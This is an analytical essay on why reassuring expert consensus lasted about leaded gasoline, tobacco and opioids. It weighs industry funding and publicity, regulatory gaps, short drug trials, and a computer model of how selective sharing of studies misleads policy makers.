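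The committee reported in 1972 that it had no conclusive evidence that low concentrations of lead in the air added to the lead in people's blood. Six years earlier, Patterson had told the senators that people in American cities had about 50% more lead in their blood than people outside cities (0.17 versus 0.11 parts per million), and had attributed the difference to the air.

Needleman also came under attack. A scientist working with the lead industry accused him in 1982 of manipulating data, and in 1991 a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a federal misconduct inquiry. Kovarik reports that Needleman's work was vindicated both times. Such attacks may have frightened younger scientists away from the subject, as Needleman feared. But the government had already given up the old view in 1977, so the attacks cannot explain why that view had lasted until then. The pressure on Byers could explain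 more, because it came when almost nobody else was studying lead and children's behaviour.

### A committee to keep the question open

Tobacco companies had no chance of monopolizing research on smoking, because by 1953 independent researchers in Britain and the United States had already published evidence against cigarettes, and more was on the way. When the chief executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December, they turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton for help with public opinion. Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, calls it the most influential public relations firm in the country, with clients in steel, oil and aircraft. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes a memo the firm wrote nine days after the meeting, which refers to "a serious problem of public relations".

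Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* that the firm's head, John Hill, advised the companies to support science rather than shun it. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee put this advice into practice. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist who had once led the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. Little believed inherited susceptibility was central to cancer, so the companies did not have to ask him to doubt the case against cigarettes.

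The committee awarded grants to scientists at universities and hospitals, mostly for research into the basic biology of cancer and other diseases. In 1963 Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, wrote that most of the research was broad and basic and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory" (quoted in TobaccoTactics, *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*). Even an excellent study of how cells divide, for example, could not show whether smoking causes lung cancer. But the grants let the companies point to a research programme and argue that everyone should wait for its results.

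This kind of funding continued for decades. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) describes tobacco companies as a large and growing source of support for basic biomedical research, worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Universities were divided over whether to accept the money. Critics thought the grants helped the industry sow doubt, regardless of the quality of the research.

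The committee's other job was publicity. In the spring of 1954 it published a booklet of statements by scientists who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, and sent it to more than 170,000 American doctors. The quotations were real, but they did not show how many scientists disagreed. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge in the government's later case against the companies, called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle".

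The companies' own scientists contributed very little to the published debate. Braun and colleagues searched a large journal database for articles with at least one author from a tobacco company. They found 8,077 published up to January 2022, but only 23 from before 1973. The search missed university scientists with tobacco grants, because the database has recorded funders only since 2008. Still, it suggests that in the years that mattered most, the companies influenced the debate through grants and publicity and hardly at all through their own findings.

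Documents like the lawyers' remark are good evidence of what the companies were trying to do, but weaker evidence that their efforts persuaded experts, as opposed to smokers. The 1959 medical journal editorial that found the evidence insufficient on both sides took exactly the position the committee was promoting, but its writer could have reached it independently.

### A letter cited 608 times

When Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in 1996, some doctors were already arguing that opioids seldom caused addiction in patients with pain. Their best-known evidence was *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. Porter and Jick worked for a Boston programme that monitored drug use in hospitals. Among 11,882 patients who had received at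 least one opioid, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it, or about 1 in 3,000.

This may have been an accurate count of what the hospital records contained. But the letter gives no doses or lengths of treatment and mentions no follow-up after patients went home. Many hospital patients take opioids for only a few days, under supervision, and stop before they leave. Their records could show almost no addiction even if the drugs were dangerous for people who took them at home for years.

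*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 later publications that cited the letter, compared with a median of 11 citations for other letters the journal printed at about the same time. Of the 608, 439 (72.2 percent) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare among patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8 percent) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Citations increased considerably after OxyContin came on the market.

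Leung and colleagues did not establish who had paid the writers, and citations would likely have risen anyway as more doctors wrote about opioids. Many writers probably copied the reference from one another without reading the letter. That would help explain how a few sentences about hospital patients came to look like an established fact about everyone with pain.

Purdue's money is easier to trace in the promotion of OxyContin. Van Zee (2009), in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin*, reports that the company held more than 40 conferences on pain management and speaker training between 1996 and 2001. More than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses attended at the company's expense. Purdue increased its sales force from 318 representatives in 1996 to 671 in 2000, and trained them to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was less than 1 percent. It used prescribing data to find doctors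 who already prescribed many opioids. In 2001 it spent about $200 million on promoting the drug and paid $40 million in sales bonuses. The average bonus for a representative was $71,500, more than the average salary.

Sales of OxyContin grew from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue and three executives pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the company's false claims that OxyContin was less addictive and less open to abuse than other opioids. The penalties came to about $634 million.

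The growth in sales does not show how much of the reassurance was due to Purdue, because doctors were also prescribing more of other opioids. Differences in marketing between states provide a better test. The belief was also older than OxyContin, so Purdue's promotion of the drug could not have created it. But the company could spread a view common among pain specialists to tens of thousands of family doctors, who had less time to check it and far more patients with back pain. The specialists were not always separate from the company, either. David Haddox, who had chaired the committee behind the 1997 consensus statement, later became a senior executive at Purdue.

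### How much sponsorship changes conclusions

*10A.3 Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019) observes that a manufacturer studying the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest that can bias both the findings and how people interpret them. The best estimate of the size of this bias comes from studies of drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

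Sponsorship bias does more damage when industry pays for nearly all of the research. If 60 percent of independent studies of a product reach a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 implies that about 80 percent of sponsored studies would do so. If industry pays for half of the research, the overall share is 70 percent, and a careful reader can still compare the two halves. If it pays for nearly all of the research, as with lead, the share is close to 80 percent and there is little or no independent research to compare it with.

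The difference did not seem to come from poor methods, since the sponsored studies were about as good as the others by the usual measures of quality and were more often properly blinded. It may instead arise because companies compare their products with weak competitors or leave disappointing results unpublished. Companies may also have good reasons for testing mainly products they expect to succeed, in which case some of the difference isn't bias. The estimate comes mostly from studies of whether treatments work, and too few of the papers compared findings about harm to settle whether sponsorship affects those in the same way.

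The most striking evidence about a harmful product comes from reviews of research, whose authors have considerable freedom in deciding what the studies add up to. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). Once Barnes and Bero accounted for these links, they found no detectable effect of a review's quality on its conclusion.

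The industry could have produced such a gap without changing anyone's mind, by finding scientists who already doubted the harm and paying them to write. The effect on readers of medical journals would be much the same, because sincere doubters publish more when they have funding. But the distinction matters for the history, because if the companies mostly amplified existing doubts, some of those doubts would have existed without them.

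### Whether the experts would have been slow anyway

Critics of the money explanation argue that other causes would have been enough to produce the delay even without industry money. The evidence is strongest for cigarettes, where much of the resistance came before the industry's campaign. Ernest Kennaway, a British cancer researcher, examined post-mortem certificates and in 1947 pointed to a connection between lung cancer and smoking. According to *Medicine and the Public*, his work carried little weight because people did not yet accept statistical correlations as a legitimate way to explain a disease. American companies set up their committee more than six years later.

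In 1999, Richard Doll gave three reasons for the early resistance to the idea that smoking causes lung cancer, and industry was not among them. Smoking was so common, among male doctors and scientists as much as other men, that it did not seem a likely threat. Researchers had hardly ever applied the new epidemiological methods to non-infectious diseases. And doctors still judged causes by Koch's postulates, rules for showing that a particular germ causes a particular disease. Because people who had never smoked sometimes got lung cancer, many doctors concluded that smoking could not be the cause, when it was one of several causes.

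The case of Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, shows how hard it can be to tell whether money or conviction led a scientist to doubt the evidence. Fisher argued that a correlation between smoking and lung cancer did not prove that smoking caused the disease, and he also advised a research committee of the British tobacco manufacturers. The historian Virginia Berridge reports that his opposition was partly political. He thought that people should receive the data and make up their own minds, and he began to criticise Doll and Austin Bradford Hill only after the *British Medical Journal* had called for discouraging people from smoking.

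The argument from overdetermination fits lead less well. Here too, doctors tended to look for recognisable illness, and hardly any were interested in subclinical harm before the 1960s. But the theory that made such harm seem impossible came mainly from the industry's laboratory, so nobody can say with confidence what doctors would have believed about lead if someone else had paid for the research.

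### Berridge and the story of "denial and delay"

In *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, Berridge makes a broader criticism of histories in which heroic scientists discover the truth while villains in industry and government suppress it. Her main example is *Denial and Delay* (1999), an account of British smoking policy by David Pollock, a former director of the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health. She thinks such books judge the 1950s by what everyone knew later and apply an American story to Britain, where the industry behaved differently.

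British tobacco companies worked closely with the government during and after the war. In 1953 they offered £250,000 over seven years for lung cancer research. Officials arranged for the money to go to the government, which passed it to the Medical Research Council, the public body that funded medical science. When Clarence Cook Little visited in 1956 on behalf of the American committee, he found that the British companies did not know which projects their money had supported. Some people in the British industry were uneasy about the Americans' reliance on public relations.

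Berridge finds other reasons for the government's caution. Tobacco duty provided 16 percent of central revenue in 1950. In 1956 Harold Macmillan, who was then in charge of the Treasury, wrote in his diary that if people really believed smoking caused lung cancer it would be "the end of the Budget". Ministers disliked telling adults how to live. Officials did not want the national government to take back responsibility for health education, and many were unsure how far to trust the new statistics.

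Ministers were also more afraid of a link between lung cancer and air pollution than of one with smoking. In 1957 the Medical Research Council drafted a statement that blamed smoking for lung cancer but added that air pollution might account for up to 30 percent of cases. A cabinet committee asked the council to reconsider, and the published version gave pollution a relatively minor part. The government had just passed a law on smoke pollution and did not want to reopen the issue, so political pressure here made the case against cigarettes look clearer. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that the government simply protected the tobacco industry.

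In an earlier paper, *Post war smoking policy in the UK*, Berridge (2002) also stresses elections. When the health minister Kenneth Robinson proposed a ban on cigarette coupons in 1968, the senior minister Richard Crossman blocked it because it would be unpopular with voters. Edmund Dell, a minister in the department closest to the tobacco industry, supported the ban.

Defenders of the money explanation could reply that the British industry was less passive than this suggests. Its largest company, Imperial Tobacco, had its statistician, Geoffrey Todd, write a report disputing Doll and Hill's findings, and the government's cancer advisers received it in February 1953. The next month, a Ministry of Health official cited the report in an internal note as one reason for doubt. Some of the uncertainty that Berridge finds among officials therefore came from the industry. But it did not delay them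 for long. A panel under the government's actuary considered both sides that year and reported in November that there was a strong presumption that smoking caused lung cancer.

Another reply is that tobacco duty was industry money too, even though it reached the government as tax. The duty supplied a sixth of the government's revenue, which gave the government a conflict of interest even without lobbying. In 1956 the most senior official at the Ministry of Health assured the Treasury that its interest was one reason for the ministry's guarded statements, and recommended keeping the subject "as quiet as we are allowed to".

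Brandt disagrees with Berridge that the uncertainty was genuine, at least for the United States. Testifying for the government in its case against the tobacco companies, he argued that scientists had reached a consensus by the mid-1950s and that only the companies kept the controversy alive. The historians Colin Talley, Howard Kushner and Claire Sterk argued in 2004 that the scientific controversy was legitimate and lasted until 1964. Berridge notes that the litigation has complicated the historians' positions. Like Brandt, Talley and Kushner had been involved in it, but they had worked for law firms on the industry's side, though they later withdrew their support for its legal position.

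Comparing British and American dates gives some idea of the American campaign's effect. The British government accepted the causal link in June 1957, and the Royal College of Physicians published its report against smoking in 1962. The Surgeon General took the corresponding American step in 1959, and the advisory committee followed in 1964. Britain was only about two years ahead each time, although its industry had run no comparable public relations campaign. The comparison is imperfect because scientists in each country read the other's work, so American doubts could have slowed the British as well. But such a small gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that the campaign alone held back American experts for a decade.

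Berridge's evidence is mostly about why a government did so little, not why experts were reassured. By the end of 1953 the government's panel had largely accepted the case against cigarettes, and ministers spent the next decade working out the least they could do in response.

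## The view that nobody was made responsible for looking

When British officials wanted to know why lung cancer was increasing, they could turn to the Medical Research Council, which had public money to investigate. No American agency had both the duty and the means to find out what leaded gasoline exhaust did to the people who breathed it. A third view holds that this is the main reason the reassurance lasted. A fall in children's test scores can reveal harm only if someone tests the children, and nobody had that job. The harm could therefore go unrecorded even if the science was easy and everyone was honest.

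### A prediction from 1925

Yandell Henderson warned of both slow, unnoticed harm and industry influence before the reassuring consensus existed. In a speech to safety engineers on 21 April 1925, he correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation" (quoted in Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). He also said that the country had to choose between following scientific experts and letting commercial interests put profit above everything else.

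A month later, at the Surgeon General's conference on leaded gasoline, Henderson said doctors could not be relied on to raise the alarm, because he thought 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would miss a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. According to the conference proceedings, he compared the problem to Danbury, Connecticut, where hat makers had long suffered from mercury poisoning. Local doctors there missed the cause even when a man's hands shook so badly that he could not lift a glass of water. Conditions began to improve after physicians who could diagnose the poisoning testified to it. The compensation commissioner could then make awards, which the insurers had to pay, and the cost came back to the manufacturers.

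### Who had to prove what

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had no comparable way to put pressure on the makers of leaded gasoline. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he opened the meeting by explaining that no federal law gave the Service jurisdiction over interstate shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities could restrict it. The Service did have a duty to investigate, but when the question first arose it had no money to do so. The Bureau of Mines did the work instead, under the contract that gave General Motors control over the results. Henderson pointed out that if gasoline had been a food, federal law would have covered it. He wanted Congress to give some part of the government at least the power to investigate such products and advise on them.

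Much of the conference was about the burden of proof, meaning who must produce evidence and what happens to the product until they do. Robert Kehoe promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, distribution would stop "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof, not fear, could justify giving it up.

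Joseph Aub of Harvard Medical School wanted the opposite rule. He calculated that adding lead to all the country's gasoline would scatter about 50,000 tons of it over the United States each year, and he thought somebody should first prove that this was not poisonous. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau agreed, noting that the companies had reported medical examinations of only 30 of the tens of thousands of people who handled the fuel.

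These rules give a company opposite incentives, since it can keep selling under Kehoe's without ever looking for harm but cannot sell under Aub's until someone has looked. Kehoe's rule might still protect the public if an independent body were searching for evidence, but no such body existed in 1925.

Detroit's health department had interviewed 170 men who handled the fuel or the concentrated additive, and found no illness it could attribute to either. Henry Vaughan, the city's health commissioner, said that a health officer could not justify stopping sales on those results, although he wanted the experiments to continue. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, was impatient with reports that nobody had been sick. He said that many people exposed to lead had vague ill health that was easy to overlook, and he thought that only very extensive studies over a long time could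 show how serious the hazard was. Cumming then appointed him to the seven-member committee that would study the hazard, which had about seven months to do so.

### What the committee studied

The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) contains the committee's report and the full investigation. The Service's doctors went to southwestern Ohio, where leaded gasoline had been in general use longest, and examined 77 drivers who used it and 57 garage workers and fuel handlers who worked with it. For comparison, they examined 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who used ordinary gasoline. They also examined 61 men from factories with a known lead hazard to check that the tests could detect lead.

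The study was careful. One doctor took each man's work history and assigned him a random number, and the other examiners did not know which group he was in. They measured the lead in his faeces and counted his stippled red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead.

The two groups of drivers had almost identical results, with definite stippling in 12 percent of each. Garage workers who handled leaded gasoline excreted somewhat more lead than those who did not, and the most exposed men excreted the most. The committee thought the fuel was probably responsible. But only 15 percent of these workers had at least 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash in their samples, compared with over 80 percent of the factory workers. Because the examinations showed no decisive sign of lead poisoning in any driver or garage worker, the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds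 for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its use.

Finding no poisoning among 134 exposed men was compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.2 percent. If a fraction p of all such workers were being poisoned, the probability of finding no cases in a random sample of n would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Burnham had counted 767,000 drivers, garage workers and service-station staff who would be directly exposed, and 2.2 percent of them is about 17,000 people. The study included no women or children, and the drivers in its comparison group worked in Dayton, where they had probably breathed exhaust from other people's leaded gasoline.

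The committee understood the main limitations of its study. Half of the exposed men had used the fuel for less than about two years, and the committee wrote that its negative result applied only to a period of that length. It acknowledged that the sample was small and that conditions might be very different if the fuel became widely used. It added that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead could cause recognisable poisoning in susceptible people, or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character".

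They therefore said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". They believed the methods they now had would let the Service follow the effects of wider use closely, and they urged it to ask Congress for the money.

### Thirty-three years without the research

The research did not take place. The Service drafted regulations for the states to adopt. These called for regular tests of at least 40 men who mixed the additive into gasoline, with the results going to the Surgeon General. Even these tests would have measured only the danger of mixing, and no state adopted the regulations. The president of the Ethyl company promised to follow them voluntarily, which apparently removed the pressure for state laws.

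According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report, Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), Ethyl had asked for advice on raising the maximum amount of additive from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres per gallon. Use of the additive had grown from 1 million pounds in 1926 to 510 million in 1956, but the Service still had no legal authority over the amount of lead in gasoline. The new committee heard technical and medical evidence from Ethyl and DuPont, and Kehoe attended as Ethyl's medical consultant.

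Its members regretted that the investigations recommended in 1926 "were not carried out". They wrote that they could have made a more objective decision if somebody had tracked the lead in people's bodies since then. Without enough medical data, they could not give a conclusive answer, and some authorities believed that Americans were already close to the limit of what they could tolerate. The existing maximum was no guide, because it was based on commercial practice in the 1920s rather than health.

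The committee nevertheless accepted the increase, on the grounds that the available data did not indicate a significant additional hazard to the public. Nobody had done the research that might have justified refusing. The committee asked the industry to proceed slowly and called for new studies "without further delay", which the Service was to conduct with the manufacturers.

A programme begun in 1926 might not have found the effect on children's intelligence quickly. Mielke, Gonzales and colleagues (2022), in *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, point out that methods for measuring sufficiently small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But cruder measurements, repeated on the same kinds of people, could have given some idea of whether the lead in their bodies was increasing.

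Some research continued after 1926 at Kehoe's industry-funded laboratory. *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards*, by Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak, describes a series of studies under way since 1924, with reports on the additive's dangers going to the company that sold it, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, in 1925, 1927 and 1928.

### The court changes the standard

Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) that before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards. That year Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Bridbord and Hanson drafted the EPA's first health-based limit on lead in gasoline. Both were in their first full-time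 jobs, and they got the assignment mainly because nobody else was available.

The agency had no irrefutable evidence of harm, but held that the law did not require it. Scientists knew that lead interfered with the production of haem, a component of haemoglobin, particularly above 40 µg/dl. Evidence was also growing that lead from exhaust collected in the dirt and dust near roads, where children could swallow it. Evidence that lead did serious damage at levels too low to cause obvious poisoning was still weak, and Hanson had trouble finding scientists who would support the rule in public. The agency proposed the rule in February 1972, revised it after industry criticism, and issued it in December 1973 after an environmental group obtained a court order forcing a decision. The rule aimed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 percent by 1980.

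Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued. On 28 January 1975, two of the three judges on a federal appeals court panel struck down the rule as arbitrary and capricious. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* criticised the panel for demanding "a high quantum of proof" and described the decision as a serious obstacle to public health regulation. The full court agreed to rehear the case.

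The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* on 19 March 1976, by five votes to four. The EPA had found "a significant risk of harm", and the majority held that this was enough. They wrote that they would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from an expert agency acting to protect public health when the law is precautionary and the evidence is uncertain because it lies at the frontier of knowledge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal that June.

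The ruling rejected Kehoe's standard but did not go as far as Aub had wanted. The government still had to produce evidence against the product, and leaded gasoline stayed on sale while it did so, but evidence of a serious risk was now enough. Herbert Needleman's study of lead and children's intelligence did not appear until 1979, so the EPA could not have defended its rule in 1976 if the court had insisted on proof of that kind of damage.

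### Opioids and the length of trials

Opioids are a harder case for this view because American drug law already required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe and effective before they could sell it. But the trials the agency accepted were far shorter than the treatment many patients went on to receive.

The main placebo-controlled trial of OxyContin for chronic pain not caused by cancer lasted two weeks and involved 133 patients with osteoarthritis. Some of them kept taking the drug for up to 18 months, but there was no comparison group and few stayed to the end. The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995 and accepted a label stating that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of a drug, although no trial had tested this claim for OxyContin.

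Later trials were only slightly longer. James Heyward and colleagues reported in 2020 that the main trials used to approve opioids for chronic pain between 1997 and 2018 had a median length of 84 days. Yet Shah, Hayes and Martin found that many patients whose first course lasted at least a month were still taking opioids a year later. A 12-week trial provides little evidence about who will be addicted after two years, though it can show whether a drug relieves pain for the length of the trial.

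The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues in *Medical Nihilism* (2018) that this is a general weakness of medical research. He maintains that researchers routinely increase a trial's power to detect benefits in ways that reduce its power to detect harms. Suppose a drug improves pain scores by half a standard deviation. By the formula used earlier for lead, a trial needs about 63 patients per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting this. If the drug also raises the rate of addiction from 1 to 4 percent, a trial needs about 420 per group for the same chance of detecting the increase. A company that has to prove only the benefit will naturally run the smaller trial.

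The choice of patients can make the imbalance worse. Trials often exclude people with other illnesses or a history of addiction, who may be the most likely to be harmed. In many opioid trials, the researchers first gave the drug to everyone and then randomised only the patients who had tolerated it and found it helpful. This is an efficient way to demonstrate pain relief, but it excludes many of the people who did badly on the drug from the comparison.

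Stegenga adds that the results of the earliest safety trials often remain unpublished, and that monitoring after approval depends heavily on doctors reporting problems voluntarily. A doctor who interprets signs of addiction as undertreated pain won't report them. The main counterargument is that larger and longer trials delay useful treatments and make them more expensive, which would hurt patients in pain. That is a good reason not to demand a five-year trial before every approval, but it does not explain why nobody had to do the long study afterwards.

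Congress did not give the FDA broad power to require safety studies of drugs already on the market until 2007. In 2013 the agency ordered the makers of long-acting opioids to measure addiction, misuse and overdose among long-term patients. This research produced the FDA's figures on addiction among new long-term users almost three decades after OxyContin went on sale.

### Whether industry kept the gap open

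The lead companies were only part of the reason nobody looked for the harm from leaded gasoline. Before lead was added to gasoline, Congress had already passed laws on food and drugs but had given the Surgeon General no power over other dangerous products. The 1959 committee did not blame industry for the missing research. Opioid trials were short partly because researchers generally design trials to test benefits.

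But the companies helped keep the gap open. Henderson told the 1925 conference that he believed other specialists had received a request like the one General Motors made to him. He said that they all wanted to work without dictation and that the company then dropped the matter. Ethyl's voluntary promise later made state laws seem unnecessary, and Kehoe's laboratory made it look as though someone was already studying the problem. The industry also tried to influence where others looked. Mielke and colleagues quote a 1969 resolution in which the board of the Lead Industries Association made it a primary objective to keep attention on old paint as the source of childhood lead poisoning.

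Cigarettes help to separate the two explanations. No American regulator had to test them for safety either, and the tobacco companies were at least as rich and determined as the lead companies. But the Medical Research Council in Britain and the American Cancer Society both paid for large studies of smoking, so the companies could dispute the results but not prevent them. A legal duty to look was not essential, as long as someone independent had the money and the interest to do it.

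The FDA's opioid studies are a different kind of test because the manufacturers paid for them. Industry funding did not prevent an unwelcome result once a regulator had decided what the companies had to measure. But by then few experts still believed that addiction was rare, so the companies had less to gain from a reassuring answer than they would have in 1996.

The creation of the EPA is the nearest thing to a direct test of this view in the case of lead. The industry was still funding most of the research and fighting regulation. Bridbord and Hanson recount that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary, and that Bridbord had to testify under oath for two days in a case brought by the largest manufacturer. Even so, two inexperienced officials produced a rule within about two years of getting the assignment. They had advantages that Henderson had lacked,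 including Clair Patterson's measurements and an environmental movement that could sue the government. But Bridbord and Hanson doubt that the federal government could have regulated lead in gasoline at all without the new agencies and the Clean Air Act.

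## The view that weak evidence is what makes industry money effective

A fourth explanation for why the reassuring consensus lasts so long is that industry money works mainly by exploiting weak evidence. When the EPA set its first limit on lead in gasoline, for example, companies objected that the evidence was too weak to act on. If every study gives the same answer, a company can do little to make experts doubt it. If studies disagree but nobody pays to promote one side, experts will usually resolve the disagreement as more results arrive. On this view, the delay becomes long when studies disagree and industry pays to promote one side, because each problem makes the other worse.

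Suppose a company pays for 100 small studies of its product and publishes only those that happen to make it look harmless. If 26 percent of the studies mislead by chance, the company will have about 26 to publish. If the harm is easier to see and only 5 percent mislead, it will have about five. Doubling the budget would add about 26 misleading studies in the first case and five in the second, so the effects of industry money and weak evidence multiply.

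Historical documents cannot easily show that the industry's campaign slowed the change in opinion. Smoking was so ingrained, among doctors and legislators as well as everyone else, that opinion might have changed slowly anyway. To separate the causes, the philosophers of science Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer simulation in which they could add or remove the propaganda while keeping everything else the same.

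### How the propaganda model works

The scientists in the model face two options, A and B. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B's success rate is higher by a small margin, but the scientists know only that it is either higher or lower by that margin. In medicine, B might be a new treatment. For a harmful product, B could stand for avoiding the product, and a success for staying healthy.

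Each scientist begins with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who think B is probably better test it a fixed number of times, while the rest use A and produce no new data about B. The scientists share their results with their contacts, and everyone revises their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A run ends when all the scientists are about 99 percent sure that B is better, or when they all prefer A, so nobody tests B any more.

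The rule is simple to apply here. If B's success rate must be either 0.55 or 0.45, a study with s successes and f failures changes the odds that B is better as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(s − f)

Six successes in ten trials multiply the odds by about 1.5, and four divide them by as much. A single small study should therefore change a reasonable person's mind only a little.

Policy makers, who can also represent the general public, do no research. They start out sceptical of B, with an average confidence of 25 percent, and revise it by the same rule when they hear from some or all of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make B look worse than A. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing. The results are all genuine, and the scientists never hear from the propagandist.

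In an example with 20 scientists, each tests B ten times a round, B's true success rate is 0.55, and a policy maker listens to ten of the scientists. On average, those ten report a total of 55 successes and 45 failures each round. But about 26 percent of ten-trial studies show fewer than five successes, so the propagandist will find about five such studies among the 20. In these, failures outnumber successes by an average of three. Passing them on adds nearly 16 more failures than successes to the policy maker's evidence, which outweighs the ten extra successes the scientists reported. After five such rounds, the policy maker's confidence in B falls from 25 percent to about 0.1 percent, whereas without the propagandist it would rise above 99.9 percent.

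Weatherall and colleagues found this pattern under a wide range of settings, with scientists almost certain of the truth and policy makers almost certain of the opposite. They ran each setting 1,000 times and left out the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer, which were at most 10 percent of runs.

### What makes evidence weak

The propagandist depends on misleading results, which become rarer as the true difference between the options grows or as studies get larger. The table applies the example's arithmetic to four cases. Its last column shows how many of the 20 scientists a policy maker must hear from for the evidence to favor the truth on average.

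| True success rate of B | Trials per study | Studies with fewer than half successes | Scientists a policy maker must hear from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1,000 | Less than 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5% | 1 |

Increasing each study from 10 to 100 trials only halves the share of studies that mislead, but it makes a large difference to policy makers because every honest report they hear is then based on ten times as much data.

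Research budgets are limited, however, so scientists often have to choose between many small studies and a few large ones. Suppose they can afford 1,000 trials, again with a true success rate of 0.55. If they run 100 studies of ten trials each, about 26 will mislead. If they run ten studies of 100 trials each, one or two will. A single study of 1,000 trials would have less than a one in a thousand chance of misleading. Someone who saw all the data would reach the same conclusion in each case, but the small studies give a propagandist far more misleading results to quote. Weatherall and colleagues therefore want universities and funders to reward a few large studies over many small ones, including large studies that find nothing.

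A propagandist with money can create small studies deliberately. In another version of the model, the propagandist tests B honestly but publishes only the unfavourable results, a strategy Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. This always worked best when the propagandist divided the work into the smallest possible studies. With money for 1,000 trials, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so failures. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues think sharing other people's results is often more effective, because it costs little and nobody can dismiss the research as industry-funded.

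The same reasoning applies to lead. If lead lowers children's IQ by 4 points, a study of 25 exposed and 25 unexposed children would find higher scores in the exposed group about 17 percent of the time. With 220 children in each group, this would happen about 0.3 percent of the time. But a company that demands proof of harm can also use studies that find lower scores in the exposed group without reaching statistical significance. At the 5 percent level, about 84 percent of the small studies and 20 percent of the larger ones would not reach significance. The policy makers in the model would interpret such results correctly, but real readers often take them to mean that there is no effect. The model may therefore understate how much a propagandist can do with small studies.

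Larger studies are not always less likely to mislead. If B's true success rate is 0.501, about 37 percent of ten-trial studies mislead, compared with about 45 percent of 100-trial studies. The ten-trial figure is lower largely because a quarter of those studies end in an exact tie, which favours neither side. A study would need nearly a million trials to have only a 2.5 percent chance of misleading, so asking for bigger studies of a harm this small helps only if they can be enormous.

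### Other ways to help or hinder the propagandist

Having more scientists work on a question can make matters worse. If the community in the example doubled to 40 and the policy maker still listened to only ten, the propagandist would have twice as many misleading results to pass on, while the number of honest reports reaching the policy maker would stay the same.

A long scientific debate can also be dangerous. Earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman with this kind of model suggested that scientists often do better when they communicate less and agree slowly, because a few unlucky results are then less likely to make everyone abandon the right answer. But if the propagandist is winning, every further round of debate takes policy makers further from the truth. Limited communication may therefore be the best arrangement for protecting scientists from error and the worst one for the public.

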